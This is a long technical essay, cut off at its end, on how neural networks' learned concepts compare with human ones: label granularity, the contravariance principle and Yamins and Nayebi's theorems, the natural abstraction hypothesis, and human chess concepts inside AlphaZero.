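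The broad labels came from CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, so the small training set benefited indirectly from a far larger one. The result therefore doesn't establish that the right labels can more than make up for a hundredfold reduction in data, although it appears to. The number of bits in a label limits how much it can specify about one picture, but not how much knowledge went into choosing the classes, as Mehta and Bonner also point out about their method. Training on 10,000 photographs with the handcrafted labels would be a better test of how much data a network needs, since a person can make those three distinctions without CLIP.

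The 10,000 photographs were also unusually varied for their number, because they included ten from each of 1,000 classes. The result could therefore owe as much to the diversity of the data as to the labels.

The test can also miss errors on individual photographs, because Mehta and Bonner averaged each network's activity over all the photographs of an object (about 14 per object) before comparing objects. A network could misjudge several photographs of a dog and still place the averaged dog correctly relative to other objects. The experiment also used only one training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

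Some human-like structure may still be learnable from little data. Passi (2025) trained a network without any labels, including labels from a larger model, by having each layer compress its activity onto the main ways natural images vary. A relatively small sample of images was enough to considerably improve predictions of fMRI responses in visual cortex. However, the experiment measured brain responses rather than similarity judgements.

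### What fine labels add

For recognising individual pictures, the evidence favours fine labels, even when the task itself is broad. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained networks either on broad classes directly or on finer classes that they converted to broad ones for the test:

| Task | Accuracy with broad labels | Accuracy with fine labels | Number of fine classes |
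|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 98.4% | 99.2% | 10 |
| Dog or cat | 92.7% | 94.7% | 10 |
| Fruit or vegetable | 89.7% | 93.2% | 17 |
| 20 groups from CIFAR-100 | 85.0% | 85.1% | 100 |

On the first three tasks, a network trained with fine labels on 40% of the photographs did better than one trained with broad labels on all of them. Chen and colleagues counted how many new pictures a network classified correctly, while Mehta and Bonner measured how it arranged the averages for whole kinds of object. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict, although this one looks like the opposite of the 10,000-photograph result.

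*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) explains why fine labels can help with a broad task. Suppose all cats share one feature, and each of k breeds has a feature of its own. The shared feature appears in every picture of a cat, but each breed's feature appears in only about one in k. If the labels are "cat" and "dog", the network learns the shared features first and soon classifies nearly every picture correctly, so little error remains to make it learn the breed features. If the labels are breeds, each breed's feature is as common within its class as the shared feature, so the network learns both.

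They proved a version of this for a small network whose inputs consist of many patches. In an "easy" picture, some patches contain the shared feature, others contain the breed's feature, and the rest are noise. A "hard" picture lacks the shared feature, and contains faint traces of the other animal's feature and a patch of strong noise. Both networks train on easy pictures only:

- With broad labels, the error on new easy pictures falls to almost nothing, but the network keeps getting a substantial share of hard pictures wrong, however long it trains within any practical limit.
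- With fine labels, the error falls to almost nothing on both kinds of picture.

Leaving hard pictures out of training exaggerates the effect, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also assumes that there are enough breeds.

The same logic suggests that fine labels might discourage some shortcuts. A network that has to tell a mallard from a gull can't rely on water alone, since both birds are usually near it. However, Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that fine labels had this effect in their preliminary test with backgrounds.

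In practice, label granularity can decide whether extra data is useful at all. Hong and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-21K with its original labels or with broader WordNet categories, then trained them further on the standard 1,000 classes:

| Classes in pretraining | Final accuracy on 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% |
| 5,995 | 81.3% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% |
| 519 | 77.5% |
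| 160 | 75.5% |
| 38 | 72.8% |

A network trained only on the standard ImageNet set reached 77.9% accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images, brought no improvement when the images were labelled with 519 classes or fewer. Those classes are broader than the ones in the final task, which makes part of the decline unsurprising. But accuracy also fell when the number of classes was reduced from 21,843 to 2,281, even though the labels were still finer than the task needed.

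### When labels are too fine or arbitrary

Pretraining on more classes doesn't always help. Hong and colleagues ran a second experiment on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs with a biological hierarchy of labels. The final task was to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. As the pretraining labels became finer, the error first fell and then rose again, and it was very high when every photograph had its own label. Telling individual photographs apart requires attention to details, such as the exact pose or lighting, that have nothing to do with the kind of animal or plant shown.

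The hierarchy also has to be meaningful. Hong and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the photographs:

- Random classes did worst.
- Clusters of similar CLIP vectors did better when each cluster stayed within one of the 11 groups than when clusters could cross between groups.
- The biological hierarchy did best, once it had more than roughly a hundred classes.

These results and the failure of pixel-based classes both suggest that labels, broad or fine, help only if they divide the pictures by properties that matter for the later task. Fine labels from a different hierarchy could be worse than broad ones that fit the task.

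### Fine distinctions under broad labels

Networks trained on broad labels often retain some finer distinctions. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu combined the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels until its representations had apparently collapsed into five points. The small variation that remained within each point still separated the two original classes.

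To measure how much information about the original classes the vectors retained, they clustered the vectors within each pair and trained a linear readout to predict the clusters. The only information they supplied about the original classes was their number and, for scoring, a way to match each cluster to a class. The readout assigned over 93% of test pictures to the correct one of the ten classes, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels. The classes within each pair remained separate even after 1,000 passes through the data.

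This worked so well partly because airplanes and dogs are easy to tell apart. With the natural groups of CIFAR-100, the network kept only some distinctions. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles, though it kept them separate from buses and trains, and it mixed crabs with lobsters. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu instead grouped the 100 classes at random, the network separated them much better. So broad labels are most likely to lose the distinctions between similar things, which fine labels exist to capture. The network's design also matters, since an older one called VGG didn't keep the original CIFAR-10 classes separate.

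A network can also keep fine information without making it prominent. In *Grafit* (2020), Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with 127 broad classes instead of 1,000, then tested it on the 1,000 classes in two ways:

| Test on 1,000 classes | Trained on 127 classes | Trained on 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.7% | 78.0% |
| Fitted linear readout | 78.1% | 79.3% |

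The nearest-neighbour test gives a picture the class of the training pictures with the most similar vectors. Networks trained on broad labels did much worse on this test than networks trained on fine labels. But the difference almost disappeared when Touvron and colleagues fitted a readout with fine labels, so the network trained on broad labels had kept nearly all the information it needed. The readout used the fine labels of the whole training set, so someone with only a few fine labels would probably see more of the disadvantage.

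This is a better outcome than in Hong and colleagues' theorem, where a network trained on broad labels never learns the rarer features properly. The difference may arise because a task with 127 classes requires many more features than one with two, and because real training sets include some hard pictures.

### Choosing labels for a purpose

Touvron and colleagues also trained a separate network on each level of the biological hierarchy in an earlier iNaturalist collection and tested each network on all the levels. Their method, Grafit, adds a second objective that trains the network to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same photograph. They scored each network by its nearest neighbours and by how it ranked all the training photographs by similarity to a test photograph. The ranking score is 100 if every photograph from the right category comes before all the others.

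| Test | Trained on 6 kingdoms | Trained on 272 orders | Trained on 8,142 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom, nearest neighbours | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Order, nearest neighbours | 61.7 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| Species, nearest neighbours | 20.4 | 42.7 | 67.7 |
| Kingdom, full ranking | 98.6 | 60.8 | 55.5 |
| Order, full ranking | 17.7 | 88.3 | 16.2 |
| Species, full ranking | 6.5 | 23.6 | 70.0 |

Finer labels helped or made almost no difference when photographs were classified by their nearest neighbours. A network trained on species could identify an animal's kingdom from nearby photographs as well as one trained on kingdoms could. But its full ranking of photographs was poor at the level of kingdoms, because learning to place photographs of the same species close together did little to rank other animals ahead of plants. Grafit's ranking also used the network's prediction of the training-level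 label, which favours the level it was trained on, but a method that ranked by similarity alone showed the same pattern.

This probably explains why findings on label granularity seem to contradict each other. RSA with human judgements resembles the full ranking because it compares distant pairs as well as close ones, and because people's judgements across a wide range of objects mostly reflect broad categories. Accuracy depends on whether a network can separate one class from the others, not on how the classes are arranged.

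A network meant to reproduce how people see the similarities between everyday things should therefore learn from a small number of well-chosen broad classes, or at least from labels that include them. Matching people's sense of broad similarity may also make a network easier for them to understand. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, people predicted where sparse autoencoder features would be active in new images, and they did better for models whose coarse similarity structure was closer to people's. Agreement on fine-grained similarity was high in all the models and didn't predict interpretability. This is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't show that training on broad labels would make features easier to interpret.

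Fine labels from a meaningful hierarchy are the better choice for pretraining a network that will later learn other tasks. They matter most when the network must recognise fine categories, especially ones that look alike. If fine labels are unavailable, an extra training objective can recover part of the lost accuracy. With only 127 broad labels for ImageNet, adding Grafit's second objective and training directly for nearest-neighbour classification raised accuracy on the 1,000 classes from 54.7% to 69.1%.

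A single network might be able to combine a human-like overall arrangement of categories with fine distinctions. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan reported in 2021 that superordinate labels such as "mammal" or "vehicle" made convolutional networks' representations more robust and more human-like. Mehta and Bonner cite this work among promising attempts to train networks on broad categories before finer ones, roughly the order in which networks learn categories by themselves. They suggest doing the same with classes derived from a network's principal components, so that broad labels establish the overall arrangement and finer ones add detail within it. However, if the second stage uses ordinary fine labels, it may again push all the classes equally far apart.

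## Why harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions

The success of eight broad classes poses a problem for a well-known argument about why networks resemble brains. The argument is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two systems that solve a hard task probably work in similar ways. Cao and Yamins (2021) named the link between difficulty and number of solutions the *contravariance principle* in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The principle was informal until Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of it in *Contravariance Theory*. The proof makes the principle's assumptions easier to check.

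### The informal principle

Cao and Yamins picture the possible settings of a network's weights as a landscape, where height stands for performance. If there is a single peak, all good solutions are close to it, and someone who understands one of them knows a lot about the others. If there are many distant peaks, which one a brain or a network reaches depends mostly on accidents of its history.

A thought experiment in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* compares sorting real photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes with telling apart two simple shapes on a plain grey background. A network could do the shape task by counting corners or by checking a few well-placed pixels. Far fewer networks can sort the photographs. Primates recognise objects in natural scenes, so a network that can sort the photographs is more likely to work the way their visual systems do.

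Formally, task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A's solutions are then a subset of B's, so Cao and Yamins call it a tautology that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. The definition doesn't rank many pairs of tasks, such as chess and face recognition, because skill at one doesn't provide skill at the other. Neuroscientists often study stripped-down tasks, which may have many dissimilar solutions, so a model can fit the data without working as the brain does. Cao and Yamins therefore recommend difficult, natural tasks.

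A harder task leaves fewer solutions by definition, but those solutions aren't necessarily more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, objects that a few very different solutions can be more varied than many nearly identical ones. Suppose an easy task has 100 solutions, of which 98 are almost the same and two are very different from those and from each other. A harder task that rules out the 98 leaves only the other two, so the average difference between solutions goes up. Whether real tasks behave like this is an empirical question.

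### Harder tasks in recurrent networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on 3,400 recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. The four tasks included remembering the last signal on each of several channels and tracking a position from speed and direction. The researchers made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening a delay or requiring a second output. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and stopped once the networks reached a fixed, low error.

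In all four tasks, the networks' dynamics (how their activity changed over time) became more alike as the task got harder. The networks also responded more consistently to trials or delays twice as long as those in training. However, their weights became more different.

Yamins and Nayebi think their theory predicts this, because networks can implement the same computation with their units reordered or rescaled, or with redundant units, but that explanation seems incomplete. Huang and colleagues already found the best reordering of units before comparing the weights. Their main networks also used the tanh function, for which Yamins and Nayebi's own appendix allows only reordering and changes of sign, not free rescaling. Redundant units are still a possible cause. Harder tasks also moved the weights further from their starting values, which could by itself increase the distances between networks.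 The experiment is good evidence that harder tasks lead to more similar computations, but not to matching units.

Huang and colleagues' results also give little support for applying the principle to similarity scores. When they compared the networks' activity without regard to its order in time, agreement didn't change consistently with difficulty. They argue that such comparisons miss what matters in recurrent networks, which compute through sequences of states, but may work better for networks without feedback. Maheswaranathan (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, had similarly found that the geometry of the activity varied greatly between architectures, while the layout of stable states and the transitions between them often appeared universal.

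Huang and colleagues found that wider networks were more consistent in their dynamics, weights and behaviour, once they controlled for how much the networks' features changed during training. This was surprising because Cao and Yamins had suggested that their approach works best with networks just large enough for the task, since spare capacity might allow more solutions.

### Weak and strong alignment

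Yamins and Nayebi's main theorems concern networks without feedback. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's activity,

z = Wh + b,

and then applies ReLU, or a smooth version of it called softplus, to each sum separately. The theorems compare two networks, A and B, by these sums before the nonlinearity.

The networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if one fixed linear map, plus constants, turns A's sums into B's for every input without losing information:

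z_B = Tz_A + a.

They are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A has its own matching unit in B, whose sum is the same apart from a constant factor.

Weak alignment looks much easier to achieve. Suppose A has one unit for how red an object is, r, and another for how square it is, s, while B has one unit for r + s and another for r − s. A linear map converts one pair into the other, so the layers are weakly aligned, but neither of B's units measures redness or squareness alone.

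ReLU makes the difference matter. A unit's output is flat while its sum is negative and rises once the sum is positive, so there is a kink at zero. A's kinks are where r = 0 and where s = 0, while B's are where r = −s and where r = s. The proof for ReLU networks uses this fact:

1. If the next layer gives a unit's output some weight, that layer's sums inherit the unit's kink.
2. If A and B are also weakly aligned at the next layer, a linear map connects those sums. An information-preserving linear map can neither create a kink nor remove one, so A and B must have kinks in the same places.
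3. Each kink lies where one unit's sum is zero. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the units that cause the kinks must match.

B therefore can't have units for r + s and r − s if the two networks also agree one layer later. For softplus, which has no kink, the proof uses the curvature in a similar way.

### The difficulty measure

The argument covers only units that are *used*. A ReLU unit counts as used only if its input sum is above zero for some of the task's inputs and below zero for others, and the next layer gives its output some weight. Two units with the same kink count as one. One can delete an unused unit, merge it with another or replace it with a linear term without changing what the network computes on the task.

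m(ε) is a narrower measure of task difficulty than the one used so far. For a given architecture and layer, it is the smallest number of units in that layer that a network can use and still bring its loss down to ε. Lowering ε can only raise m(ε) or leave it unchanged.

Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, their relevant units meet the conditions for being used, and A has a loss of at most ε, then

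share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ m(ε)/d,

where d is the width of the earlier layer. The guarantee depends on both numbers:

| Width, d | Used units required, m(ε) | Guaranteed share of matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

These are minimums. In the second row, the other 90 units may or may not match. If network A happens to use 80 of its 100 units, all 80 have partners, even though the task needs only 10. The units match because of weak alignment at two layers, which the theorem assumes. Difficulty only guarantees that there are many used units to match.

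Applying the formula to a real network requires an estimate of m(ε), which Yamins and Nayebi don't provide. They expect it to be a moderate or large share of a layer's width in many trained networks, partly because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra units are useful. They propose estimating it by pruning units or retraining networks with a narrow layer. The guarantee needs a lower limit on m(ε), which is harder to establish with these tests than an upper limit. If a network succeeds with 40 used units, m(ε) is at most 40, but if training fails with 30, m(ε) could still be 30 or less, because a better training run might have succeeded.

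Real networks are also never exactly weakly aligned. A second theorem allows for this by subtracting from m(ε)/d a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch at the two layers. As the mismatch approaches zero, the required units eventually match as closely as one likes. The penalty includes a constant that Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated for any architecture, so the theorem doesn't yet give a figure for an actual pair of networks.

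### How agreement spreads backwards

The first theorem doesn't explain why separately trained networks would be weakly aligned in the first place. Yamins and Nayebi propose *zippering* as the explanation, named after a pattern that Imran Thobani and colleagues found in 2025 in AlexNet-like networks trained from different starting weights. A linear map matched the networks closely before each nonlinearity and less closely after it, and the match recovered at the next layer's sums.

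The zippering theorem works backwards from the output:

1. Suppose the outputs of two networks are weakly aligned.
2. Each output is a weighted sum of the activity of the units one layer earlier. If those layers contain no redundant units, then with rare exceptions only one set of units could have produced these outputs, apart from reordering and rescaling. The units in that earlier layer must therefore match.
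3. Layers with matching units are also weakly aligned, so the same reasoning applies one layer further back.

The condition in the second step is called *minimality*. Without it, one could add several layers that together do nothing, changing the internal representations but not the output. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, in minimal networks, most arrangements of this kind are impossible and the rest occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so randomly chosen weights would never produce one.

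However, trained weights aren't chosen at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open. Training can lead to very special arrangements, such as neural collapse, in which all the examples of a class shrink towards a single point.

Two classifiers can label every photograph correctly and still not meet the condition that their outputs be weakly aligned, because a correct label requires only that the right class get the highest score. For a photograph of a beagle, one network might give the second-highest score to "poodle" and the other to "teapot".

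Difficulty plays a smaller part in this theorem than its role in the theory suggests, since m(ε) doesn't appear in the theorem. Yamins and Nayebi reason that a hard task uses most of a network's units and leaves little room for alternative solutions. But the theorem would apply equally to two minimal networks that solve an easy task and have matching outputs. It is closer to "networks without redundancy that compute the same function have the same units" than to "harder tasks have fewer solutions".

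The theorem therefore depends heavily on minimality. Kumar and colleagues' networks all drew the same skull with quite different components, so the theorem's conditions can't all have held for them.

With approximate agreement, errors can grow on the way back. Let e be the mismatch at the output, and let L be the largest factor by which a mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before it. The share of units that match with accuracy θ, k layers back, is at least

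1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d),

if L is the same for every layer. With invented values of e = 0.01, L = 2, θ = 0.9 and d = 100, at least 90% of units match five layers back and at least 59% six layers back. Seven layers back, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. A deep network would need either very close agreement at the output or errors that barely grow.

### Where the theorems leave room: RSA, CKA and transformers

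Two networks can compute the same function with matching units and still get a low RSA score. Suppose A has one unit for redness and one for squareness, while B has M identical copies of the redness unit and one squareness unit. If B divides the redness unit's outgoing weight among the copies, the next layer gets exactly the same sums. But redness now counts M times in B's similarity table. If the two features have equally strong and uncorrelated similarity tables, the RSA score is

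(M + 1) / √(2(M² + 1)).

The score is 1 with a single copy, 0.89 with three copies and 0.77 with ten, and it approaches 0.71 as the number of copies, M, grows. In other cases it can fall further. Rescaling a unit, or adding units whose effects cancel out, can also change the score without changing the function the network computes. CKA has the same weakness. A linear readout is much less sensitive to copies because it can reweight them.

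Yamins and Nayebi therefore propose a corrected RSA. The simplest version removes redundant units, then scales each remaining unit's activity to the same overall size, so that each distinct unit counts once. They prove that this version gives a perfect score when two networks meet the conditions of the exact theorems. Another correction gives more weight to units that matter more to the next layer.

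The theory therefore predicts that, among networks that do well on hard tasks, linear readouts will track behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA. A 2024 comparison by Yiqing Bo and colleagues found the reverse, but Yamins and Nayebi reply that it included many networks with random weights or poor performance, to which the theory doesn't apply. They ask for a test limited to networks that do well on hard tasks, which nobody has yet run.

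In transformers, how closely units should match between networks depends on the part of the network. A transformer passes a vector, called the *residual stream*, from block to block, and each block's attention and MLP layers add to it. No nonlinearity of the relevant kind acts on the vector's individual entries, so one could mix the entries and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. The theorems therefore guarantee only weak alignment in the residual stream. MLP neurons do pass through a nonlinearity one by one, so under the theory's conditions they should match between networks. Attention heads should also match, apart from some internal freedom. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why an earlier study of vision transformers, which examined the residual stream, found little sign of matching units.

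This gives a theoretical reason to study MLP neurons, as Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers did. It doesn't imply that people can interpret those neurons, because two networks could share a neuron that responds to something people have no name for.

### From other networks to people

These theorems all apply to systems that solve the same task. To extend them to people, we have to assume that the brain solves the network's task too, that both are close to minimal, and that the relevant part of the brain resembles the kind of layered network the theorems cover. Yamins and Nayebi call the convergence of brains and networks "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks, but they only speculate that brains are minimal, reasoning that redundant neurons would waste energy.

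Cao and Yamins had already noted that the inference can fail when a species has a feature because its ancestors had it, or because its development allowed little else, even though the task permitted other solutions. A network trained on the same task need not share that feature. Even their example of successful convergence is partial, since the fins of unrelated swimming animals are alike in the ways that matter for swimming but differ in others.

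Even if all networks learned the same concepts, those concepts might not be human ones. For example, if every minimal network that adds modulo 113 uses trigonometric functions, contravariance holds, but the networks share a solution that people don't use.

### Do eight classes refute the principle?

Mehta and Bonner, who cite Cao and Yamins, take the success of their own broad labels as evidence that the objectives needed for brain-like vision may be "far more rudimentary" than earlier work suggested. At least three replies are possible, all inferred from the two lines of work, since neither paper tests them.

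A task with few labels can still be hard, because m(ε) depends on how much computation it takes to get from the pixels to the label, and the number of bits in the label doesn't determine that. Telling natural objects from manufactured ones in any photograph, from any angle and in any light, may require many of the same features as naming them. Cao and Yamins's easy task used simple shapes on grey backgrounds, whereas Mehta and Bonner kept the natural photographs.

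The failure of labels derived from raw pixels fits this reply. Each bit of those labels depended only on whether a weighted sum of pixel values was above its median, and a network needs very few nonlinear units to compute that.

But difficulty can explain only why eight classes do about as well as 1,000, not why they do better. The handcrafted classes were combinations of ImageNet's classes, so any network that names the 1,000 classes can also provide the handcrafted labels. By Cao and Yamins's definition, the 1,000-class task is at least as hard, and yet the handcrafted labels led to a better match with people's judgements. (The definition doesn't rank the CLIP-derived classes, because Mehta and Bonner assigned those photograph by photograph, and one ImageNet class could be split between several of them.)

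A better explanation for the advantage may be that RSA is sensitive to geometry that the theorems don't constrain. The fitted readouts of the brain data suggested that broad labels may mainly change the proportions of features that both kinds of network have. Mehta and Bonner didn't fit readouts to the human judgements, so it is unclear whether doing so would also remove the larger advantage there.

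This reply limits what the theory can explain. How similar a dog seems to a lizard or a car depends on how much weight a person gives to each feature. If the theorems don't determine those weights, then contravariance might explain which features a network has, but it can't explain why things that people find similar also have similar representations in the network.

The third possibility is that people don't solve the harder task. A harder task narrows the set of solutions, but this brings networks closer to people only if the human solution remains in the set. ImageNet requires a network to distinguish many breeds of dog that most people can't name. Training on those breeds could move a network away from the human solution, while eight broad classes require mostly distinctions that people already make. On this view, a task's content matters as well as its difficulty, which fits Cao and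 Yamins's advice to choose tasks that resemble what the brain evolved to do.

### An experiment that could decide

Part of the question can be tested without human data. Mehta and Bonner trained three networks with different starting weights for each main set of labels, and plan to release them. If harder tasks make solutions more alike, the three 1,000-class networks should agree with each other more than the three trained on eight handcrafted classes do, both when compared through a linear map and when compared unit by unit. If they don't, the principle doesn't hold for these tasks.

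To separate difficulty from content, researchers could add a set of labels that Mehta and Bonner didn't use, made by assigning the 1,000 ImageNet classes to eight groups at random:

| Labels | Maximum bits per photograph | Probable difficulty | Broad groups that people recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pixel-based classes | 3 | Very low | No |
| Eight handcrafted classes | 3 | Unknown | Yes |
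| Eight random groups of ImageNet classes | 3 | High | No |
| Original 1,000 classes | About 10 | High | No |

The random groups would be hard to learn because beagles and poodles would often belong to different groups, and the members of a group would have nothing simple in common. Researchers could check the difficulty of each task by retraining networks with one layer made progressively narrower. They could then use raw and corrected representational similarity analysis (RSA), along with readouts fitted to people's judgements, to compare all the networks with people.

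If difficulty drives the match with people, networks trained on the random groups should match people well, even though the groups are arbitrary. If the networks have similar features in different proportions, the advantage of the handcrafted classes should shrink or vanish under corrected RSA and fitted readouts. If networks trained on the handcrafted classes still match people best on every measure, and those classes are also easier than the random groups and the original 1,000 classes, then the content of the labels matters more than task difficulty, at least for matching people's sense of similarity.

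## Whether concepts stay human when performance exceeds ours

If contravariance holds, systems that are good at a hard task should resemble each other, but they may not resemble people. This matters most once a system does the task better than any person. Its concepts might still be ones that people have or could learn, because the world favours them. Or they might become more alien as performance rises past ours, as the falling end of Olah's curve predicts. Chess, Go and image recognition offer some evidence on which prediction is right.

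### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The first prediction comes from the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. It has three parts:

- *Abstractability*. Most details of a system make no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there.
- *Human compatibility*. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
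- *Convergence*. A wide variety of learners, including people and neural networks, come to use roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a sealed box. Collisions soon scramble each molecule's movements so thoroughly that nobody could predict them. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay constant, and nothing else helps predict what the gas will do later. This is a fact about gases, so it should hold whether a person, an alien or a machine is making the prediction.

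Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be discrete, with no concept that is almost but not quite "tree". This would explain how a child can learn a word from a few examples, since there would be few meanings to choose from. A mind could still lack some of these concepts. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but would quickly acquire one if they moved somewhere cold.

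The natural abstraction hypothesis applies more clearly to the things people value than to human values themselves. People care about trees and other people, not the positions of atoms. Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but much less sure about human values as a whole, partly because they differ between cultures. A system could therefore share our concept of a person without having any compact concept of what is good for a person.

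Part of the argument for convergence is now a theorem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They ask when one agent's latents must be functions of the other's, so that a translation exists. Their answer involves two conditions:

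- *Mediation*. Once the latent is known, the parts of the system carry no further information about each other.
- *Redundancy*. Any one part is enough to work out the latent.

Suppose someone flips a bent coin a million times on Monday and a million times on Tuesday. The first agent's latent is the coin's bias, which we can estimate almost exactly from either day's flips. The second agent uses some other latent that accounts for everything the two days have in common, so the days are independent given that latent. If the bias could still vary with the second agent's latent fixed, Monday's flips would give information about the bias, and so about Tuesday's flips, and the days would not be independent. The second agent's latent must therefore determine the bias, whatever else it contains.

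The theorem doesn't establish that "dog" or "honest" meets the two conditions. A translation may also exist without being simple, so a linear readout might miss it. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but a system that outperforms people presumably makes better ones. The assumption is therefore least likely to hold above human level, where the two predictions differ.

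### Concepts that depend on the learner

Critics of the hypothesis argue that learners converge mainly because they are alike. Even people, who have nearly identical brains, don't always share concepts. Some traditional navigators in the Pacific track a voyage by imagining how a third island, separate from the origin and destination, moves against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some thought the island was an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes imaginary.

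A thought experiment isolates the effect of goals on concepts. Two programs perceive a 6-by-6 grid in the same way, and each can turn its squares black or white. The first scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The second scores points for a white rim and a black centre. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably contain something like the concept "top half" and the second something like "centre". Neither concept would be useful for the other program's goal.

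Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the programs would learn each other's concepts if they shared a grid and had to predict each other's moves. That seems right, but it weakens the hypothesis, which then describes the concepts available to learners without predicting which ones a particular learner will have. The hypothesis also becomes harder to test, since any missing concept might be one the learner didn't need.

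Huh and colleagues found that different networks develop similar representations, but this could be because most networks learn from photographs and text that people produced, about things people find interesting. A better test would use a system that outperforms people and never learned from them.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero comes close to this. It learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or labels. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are promising, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. The combined system plays better than any person.

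McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had learned concepts that human players use. They took many of these concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They fitted linear readouts to predict the concepts from each of the network's 20 main layers at many points during training. As controls, they tried to predict the same concepts directly from the board, and to predict random numbers from the network.

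Many human concepts became readable from AlphaZero's layers during training, and much of the improvement came early. Accuracy for many of them began to rise around step 32,000 of 1,000,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Stockfish's overall assessment of a position was hardly readable before step 16,000. By step 64,000, a readout from the tenth layer explained over 75% of the variation in that assessment, and accuracy levelled off at about step 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

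The network could also detect when the opponent was threatening checkmate, and did so more accurately in later layers. It had apparently learned to look at least one move ahead without the search.

McGrath and colleagues used human chess concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the value of the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important only later. Human beginners also tend to count pieces before they learn to judge a position, but AlphaZero's preferences among openings developed differently from those in the history of human chess.

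Some concepts didn't fit this pattern. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop was never very readable, and a few others stayed close to zero throughout. Many of these involved pawns. The method may be the cause, because the readouts could draw on only a small share of a layer's 16,384 activations, which makes it hard to read a concept spread across many squares.

Other concepts became readable in early layers but much less readable in later ones. For Stockfish's measure of material imbalance, this drop appeared after about 100,000 training steps. This is the study's closest match to the falling end of Olah's curve, since a human concept became harder to read as the network's play improved. However, the network may use the concept in an early layer and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear readout can't recover.

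A network's concept can differ from a human formula and still be easy for people to understand. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the readout's prediction of Stockfish's assessment was furthest off. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays out the whole exchange before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through the exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

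### Readable but perhaps not used

A successful readout doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses the concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two requirements for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must affect the network's output as the concept would lead us to expect. For example, a part that represents addition should be active during sums, and the network should get sums wrong without it. The buzzsaw feature in the CoinRun agent met both requirements, at least roughly. When the researchers removed it, the agent began losing to buzzsaws.

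The AlphaZero readouts meet only the first. McGrath and colleagues point out that a readout may even have found something that only accompanies the human concept. They considered testing this by changing the network's activity, but warned that doing so could push the network into states that never occur in normal play. Changing the board instead is also a problem, because changing one chess concept can change another. For instance, a queen that is shielding its king can't be moved out of danger without exposing the king to check.

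The readouts also couldn't have revealed an alien concept, or how much else the network knows, because each one started from a concept that people had already defined. McGrath and colleagues did try splitting the network's activity into components without starting from human concepts, and some of these components related to its choice of move, but they present this only as a proof of concept. The readouts give good evidence that much of human chess knowledge is available inside a network that never learned from people, which counts against the idea that human concepts appear only in networks trained on human data.

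Freiesleben reviews the evidence and concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Features learned for one task often help with another, which suggests these features are fairly general. But networks also make strange errors on slightly altered images, and some rely on fine textures that predict the right label but that people don't use.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

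To find concepts that people lack, researchers have to start from the machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero, starting from positions where two late versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 68% against the other, so these positions probably required something that AlphaZero learned late.

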